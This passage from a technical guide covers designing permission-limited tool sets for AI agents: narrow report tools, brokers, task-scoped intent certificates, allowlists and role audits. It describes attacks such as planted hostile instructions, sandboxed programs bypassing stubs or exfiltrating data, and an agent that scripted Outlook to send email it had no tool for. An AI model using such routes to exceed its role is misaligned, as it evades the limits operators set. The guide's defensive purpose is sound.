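The token counts, completion rates and times in the Anthropic, Cloudflare, Red Hat and Vercel posts measure capability and resource use, as do the tests by AIMultiple, Goyal, Alier Forment and colleagues, and Shi, Pang and Li. None of these results measures how often an agent exceeded its role or followed a hostile instruction. For example, Vercel's benchmark would still have counted a correct answer from d0 as a success if d0 had read a payroll table along the way.

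The security claims mostly describe designs rather than test results. Carey says that Cloudflare runs the agent's code without a file system or environment variables and blocks outside connections by default. These limits are useful, but the token and completion figures don't measure how well they work. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* rates MCP higher on security because MCP servers expose only declared operations, while command-line programs give full access by default. That reasoning fits a narrow tool like `look_up_order`, but a general-purpose tool like `run_sql` is also a declared MCP operation. Pan and Hou's experiment also measured task success, and its figures on risk levels come from ordinary use without a simulated attacker.

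The tests of Progent and ToolFence, discussed earlier, covered both attacks and ordinary tasks, but they compared defences rather than narrow and generic tools. To compare the tools on both, researchers could give two groups of agents the same work and the same credential, but give one group narrow tools and the other SQL or a shell. They would plant hostile instructions in some of the records, then count the completed tasks and the forbidden effects in each group.

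The study by Alier Forment and colleagues comes closest to showing a security problem, although they weren't looking for one. Agents frequently ignored the interface they had been assigned. Those assigned to MCP still had a shell, so the researchers had to make sure it had no GitHub credentials. An agent could write a `gh` command, but GitHub would refuse it.

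## How can a set of tools be designed so that role limits hold?

Maria's shop can choose a design between ten narrow tools and one tool that accepts any SQL. These designs differ in how much an agent can do without a developer's help and in which component enforces the limits.

### Reports with fixed queries

Most support reports repeat the same few questions for different dates. A developer can write each query once and let the agent fill in the dates:

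```python
def report_shipping_delay(caller, start, end):
    return reports_db.execute(
        "SELECT avg(shipped_on - ordered_on) FROM orders "
        "WHERE region = %s AND ordered_on BETWEEN %s AND %s",
        (region_of(caller), start, end))
```

The `%s` marks are placeholders for values. The database library keeps those values separate from the query, so a value can't run as a command even if it looks like SQL. The region comes from Maria's verified identity, and the tool has no argument that would let the agent change it.

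A report tool keeps the main saving of `run_sql` because the database still does the calculation, but it answers only one question. If Maria wants the delay for each delivery company, a developer has to write another query. Someone also has to update the queries when the orders table changes.

In its October 2026 guidance for Foundry, its platform for building agents, Microsoft advises developers to offer narrow tools for business operations, such as `check_order_status`, instead of `run_sql`, `call_url` or `execute_command`. PromptQL's *How to Give AI Agents Safe Access to Warehouse Data*, a vendor's guide, describes a looser design in which an agent writes its own SQL but sees only a database view built for one purpose, with personal fields masked. The agent can then answer more unplanned questions, but someone has to build and check a view for each purpose.

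### Separate tools for reading, changing and deleting

Listing and deleting share a tool name on Copilot Studio's MCP server. Giving each its own tool would let an operator permit one without the other, but would make the tool list longer.

Operators can also separate reading from writing on a server they don't control. Davies (2026), in *Per-Role Tool Catalogs for Your MCP Server*, sets up two addresses on a Zuplo gateway, both leading to GitHub's MCP server. One address offers tools that read files and search code, and the other adds tools such as `merge_pull_request`. The gateway checks the user's group in the company directory and refuses support staff who connect to the second address. Davies warns against checking the agent's identity instead, because each user would then get the combined access of all the agent's users.

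Splitting a tool into several doesn't limit what each one can do if they all use the same account. For example, if the shop replaced `run_sql` with `read_sql` and `write_sql` but ran both under the old account, `read_sql` could still change prices. Similarly, one of Microsoft's MCP servers labels each tool as read or write, which helps an administrator sort the tools but doesn't restrict what they do.

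### A generic tool for a role that may use all of it

The condition on effects, E(t, c) ⊆ P(r), allows a generic tool if the role may do everything that the tool's credential permits. The shop's analysts, who answer questions nobody planned for, can keep `run_sql` if it runs under an account that reads only what analysts may read. They lose none of SQL's flexibility for reading.

The shop has to keep the account's permissions matched to the role. If a developer lets the account read the payroll table for one report, every analyst's agent can read it from then on. Hostile text can still lead an agent to run a query that its analyst is allowed to run but didn't want.

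Some users have far more rights than their agents need. Snowflake's *Secure AI Agents* describes Restricted Session Scopes, a feature of its data warehouse that limits what an agent can do with a user's account and can't give it rights the user lacks. In the example, agents may read any table but write only to one sandbox database, and they can't take on administrative roles. The limits apply only to sessions that Snowflake recognises as an agent's. To be recognised, outside agents must either identify themselves at login or use a special type of account, so operators should check that they do.

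### Programs that can call only the role's functions

An agent can write programs to get the savings described in the previous section without having unrestricted access to the shop's systems. Its program runs in a sandbox containing a stub for each tool that the role permits. A stub is a small function that passes its name and arguments to a broker, a program outside the sandbox. The broker holds Maria's token, checks that her role permits the tool, runs the tool with a credential that never enters the sandbox, and returns the result. For example, Maria's agent could write a program that looks up 30 orders in a loop and returns only the late ones.

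The broker has to make this check because the agent's program may be able to alter anything inside the sandbox, including the stubs. Omitting the stub for `change_price` hides the function, much as a discovery filter hides a tool, but the program could still send the broker a request with that name.

If the sandbox also contains the database password and can reach the database, the program can bypass the stubs by opening its own connection. It can then do whatever the account permits, and the broker never receives those requests. The role's limits then fail for the same reason as with `run_sql`.

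A program with open network access can exceed its role's limits even without a key. It could read customer records through permitted functions and send them to an outside address. It might also reach internal services that accept requests from any computer on the company's network.

Some operators keep the key outside the sandbox and have a proxy add it to outgoing requests, so the program can use the key without seeing it. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker of KloudStax says that a proxy that attaches credentials to any request is "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". He recommends a list of permitted destinations, a separate identity for each agent and minimal rights. The destination list isn't enough on its own, because a program that can send any request to the shop's database service could still change prices.

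The shop has to maintain the broker as well as the sandbox. This design also makes bulk collection easy, because one short program can call `look_up_customer` thousands of times, so the broker should count calls and limit them. Microsoft's Foundry guidance includes a sample agent that may read at most 20 invoices per run. Under the same cap, collecting 40,000 customer records would take 2,000 runs, and a daily limit could stop it sooner.

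### The shop's new catalogue

The shop can now replace support's `run_sql` with three reports: orders by status, average shipping delay and tickets per week. It gives `run_sql` to a new analyst role.

| Tool | Support | Analyst | What its database account can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | Yes | No | Read orders |
| `look_up_customer` | Yes | No | Read customers |
| `list_tickets` | Yes | No | Read tickets |
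| `add_ticket_note` | Yes | No | Read tickets and add notes |
| `report_order_counts` | Yes | No | Read orders |
| `report_shipping_delay` | Yes | No | Read orders |
| `report_ticket_counts` | Yes | No | Read tickets |
| `run_sql` | No | Yes | Read products and limited views of orders and customers |

Neither list includes the five tools that support never had. All seven support tools now take the caller's region from her verified identity, which also stops `look_up_order` from returning orders from outside that region. The analysts' views leave out names, addresses and delivery notes. Removing the notes protects personal data and keeps customer-written text away from an agent that can query every region.

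The next table recomputes what each role can do, assuming that the analysts' account can't call stored functions with extra rights.

| Hidden tool | Support, old catalogue | Support, new catalogue | Analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| `update_address` | Changes any address | None | None |
| `change_price` | Changes any price | None | None |
| `delete_customer` | Deletes any customer | None | None |
| `export_customers` | Reads the whole table in one query | Reads northern customers one at a time | Reads customer numbers and regions |
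| `issue_refund` | Falsifies the refund record | None | None |

Support can still run its routine reports but not unplanned ones. For example, a manager who asks which products customers returned most often after a price rise now needs an analyst. Support's tool list grows from five to seven, which adds about 1,900 tokens to each request at the earlier estimate of 950 per tool.

Assigning both roles to one person would undo part of this work, because the earlier Python sketch gives a caller the tools of all her roles together. Her agent could read hostile text through `list_tickets`, query every region's orders through `run_sql`, and disclose the results through `add_ticket_note`. The shop can prevent this by issuing a token for one role at a time.

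### Narrowing by task

When Maria asks whether order 10482 has shipped, her agent needs only one of support's seven tools. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose a gateway that narrows a role's permissions to fit each request. Progent and ToolFence also set rules for each task, but the descriptions above cover how they check calls. This gateway both checks calls and shortens the tool list.

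The gateway first turns the user's message into a short-lived record called an intent certificate, which sets an envelope of permitted effects. A simplified one for Maria's question might contain:

```json
{
  "intentClasses": ["read"],
  "resourceBounds": { "order_id": "10482" },
  "effectBounds": { "allowMutation": false, "allowExport": false },
  "confidence": 0.95,
  "expiresAt": "2026-11-20T10:05:00Z"
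}
```

Only the user's own message can justify a certificate, not attachments, tool results or the agent's memory. A language model may write the certificate, but the gateway still applies the role's ordinary limits. A mistaken certificate can therefore fail to narrow the role, but it can't give the agent more than the role allows.

Before the model plans anything, the gateway removes every tool that doesn't fit the envelope. After the model proposes a call, the gateway checks the kind of action, the records involved, any quantities or date ranges, and the risk. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, a user asks for a new entry of 23.50. The model may see the tool that creates entries, but the gateway blocks a call for 2,350. If a call fits the request, the gateway may let it run immediately, save it as a draft, or require confirmation.

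If the gateway can't put a limit on a call's effects, it refuses the call or asks the user to clarify. It would therefore have to refuse most uses of `run_sql` unless it could parse the queries reliably, so this approach suits narrow tools best.

Zhu and Wang ran 306 trials in which three open-weight models wrote the certificates and chose the calls. All the tasks were synthetic.

| Type of request | Trials | Result |
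|---|---|---|
| Attack or ambiguous request | 198 | No unsafe effect completed, but 40 unsafe drafts accepted |
| Legitimate request | 108 | None completed, but 36 saved as drafts for review |

The 40 unsafe drafts changed no business data, but a busy reviewer might approve one. In 24, the amount exceeded the request. In the other 16, misleading tool information had steered the agent towards creating a record. Of the 72 legitimate requests that didn't produce a draft, 67 failed because the model's call was malformed, so the security rules weren't the only obstacle to useful work.

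The certificates may not be what prevented unsafe effects. They ran on top of OpenPort, an earlier design by Zhu, Wang and colleagues that already turned risky changes into drafts, and no trial tested the same models with OpenPort alone. In a separate set of 176 scripted cases, OpenPort without certificates also had no unsafe executions.

Another experiment separated the effects of filtering and checking. On 54 attack tasks per model, models proposed unsafe calls in 50% to 93% of tasks when they saw the full tool list, and in 44% to 70% when they saw the filtered one. When the gateway also checked the calls, it accepted none of the unsafe ones. Filtering before planning helped, but the check afterwards provided most of the protection on these tasks.

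The models correctly identified the kind of action a user wanted for 73% to 85% of requests, but correctly identified the limits on which records it covered for only 18% to 58%. Zhu and Wang tried stricter matching of amounts and records on the saved results. It would have refused all 40 unsafe drafts but also cut the legitimate drafts from 36 to 15. They wrote the stricter rules after seeing the failures, so the rules might work less well on new attacks.

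Microsoft announced a commercial version of the same idea, called Dynamic Permissions, in October. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026), it gives an agent authority for one approved task, and that authority can shrink or expire as the task changes or ends.

### Task limits and MCP's fixed lists

The Model Context Protocol allows a server's tool list to depend on the caller's authorization, so a server can apply task limits by reading them from a short-lived access token. The shop's server would return one tool for a request with Maria's shipping-question token and seven for a request with her ordinary support token, regardless of which request came first. It would break the protocol's rule on tool lists if it stored her last question and used it to shorten the next list for the same token.

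In Zhu and Wang's design, a task that moves from reading to deleting needs a second certificate. Suppose a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete the one the user approves. The first certificate lets the agent only find and show the records. After the user chooses a record, the gateway issues a second certificate for deletion.

Task tokens make caching less useful because each new token needs its own stored tool list. An operator can avoid this by leaving the role's list unchanged and enforcing the task's limits only when the agent calls a tool, but the agent will then see tools it can't use for the task.

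### An audit of each role

An operator can test a tool catalogue by starting with the effects that each role must not cause, rather than with the list of tools, because an agent can sometimes cause an effect without a dedicated tool. *Your Agent Has a Side Door* (Greenberg, 2026) retells a conference story in which an employee wanted an agent to send an email, but the company hadn't given it an email tool. The agent wrote a script that sent the message through Outlook with the employee's access. Greenberg suggests choosing an action, listing every route to it, including a shell, a signed-in browser and any stored token, and noting whose identity each route would present to the service.

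Microsoft's Foundry guidance starts similarly, with what it calls a capability contract. The sample contract lets an agent read one approved invoice and forbids it to list, upload, overwrite or delete invoices. Microsoft adds that a requirement isn't enforceable until someone can turn it into a permission, a tool schema or a runtime check.

The operator then takes each forbidden effect and asks whether any argument to any visible tool could produce it, with the credential that the tool actually uses. This means reading the server's code as well as the tool's description. It also means considering repeated calls and combinations of tools. At Maria's shop, part of the result for support might look like this:

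| Effect that support must not cause | Closest visible tool | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Change a price | None | Pass |
| Read an order from another region | `look_up_order` | Pass, because the server checks the region |
| Collect every northern customer's record | `look_up_customer` | Gap until the server limits records per day |
| Show one customer's data to another | `add_ticket_note` | Gap, because no check tracks where the text came from |

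The labels are adapted from *Five Questions, Five Drills* (2026), in which Wiggers built repeatable tests for an agent on Foundry. Each check reports pass, fail or gap and identifies who enforces the control. Knowing who enforces the control would have helped in Gomez's demonstration, where the server enforced nothing.

Next, the operator calls the hidden tools directly, using a support account on a test copy of the system. The arguments should be valid, because a call that fails over a bad order number doesn't show whether the role limit works. After each refusal, the operator checks that the record hasn't changed, then repeats the call with a role that is allowed to use the tool, to confirm that the test works. The operator should make the calls both through the gateway and straight to the server.

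The operator should also test again after removing a caller's role. Aptible's *Tool-level access control* describes a gateway that stores each caller's permitted tools for 120 seconds, so a caller could keep using a tool for up to two minutes after losing the right to it. The shop has to decide whether that delay is acceptable for refunds.

An audit applies only to the system as it was when audited. Aptible recommends reviewing permissions when someone changes roles, a server's tools change or the company adds a server. The shop should also repeat the audit when a database account gains rights or another program starts acting on the data. Microsoft (2026) advises giving each agent a named owner, who could be responsible for these checks.

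The owner can detect new tools by saving each server's tool list and comparing it with the current one. Relying on an agent's client to report changes is risky. A user of Cursor's command-line agent reported in *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session* that the agent ignored the server's change notices until the session restarted. Comparing lists will still miss a tool whose code has changed but whose name and description have not.

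### Allowlists and wildcard grants

When a server update adds a tool, the way the operator wrote the permissions determines who can use it before the next audit. An allowlist names each permitted tool, while a wildcard grant permits every tool on a server. Aptible gives the example of a server for the note-taking service Notion that adds `notion_delete_page`. With a wildcard, everyone with the role can delete pages immediately, whereas with an allowlist nobody can until an administrator adds the tool. Davies uses allowlists on both GitHub addresses for the same reason.

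Wildcards take less work, and users get useful new tools without waiting. Aptible considers them acceptable for administrators, whom the company already trusts, and recommends allowlists for roles that handle sensitive data or could do serious damage. But trusting an administrator doesn't mean trusting the text that the administrator's agent reads, so the agent should have its own role with an allowlist. Aptible also recommends separate permissions for agents.

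A role can gain access to new data without any change to its allowlist if the account behind a permitted tool, such as `snowflake_query` in Aptible's sample configuration, is given that access.
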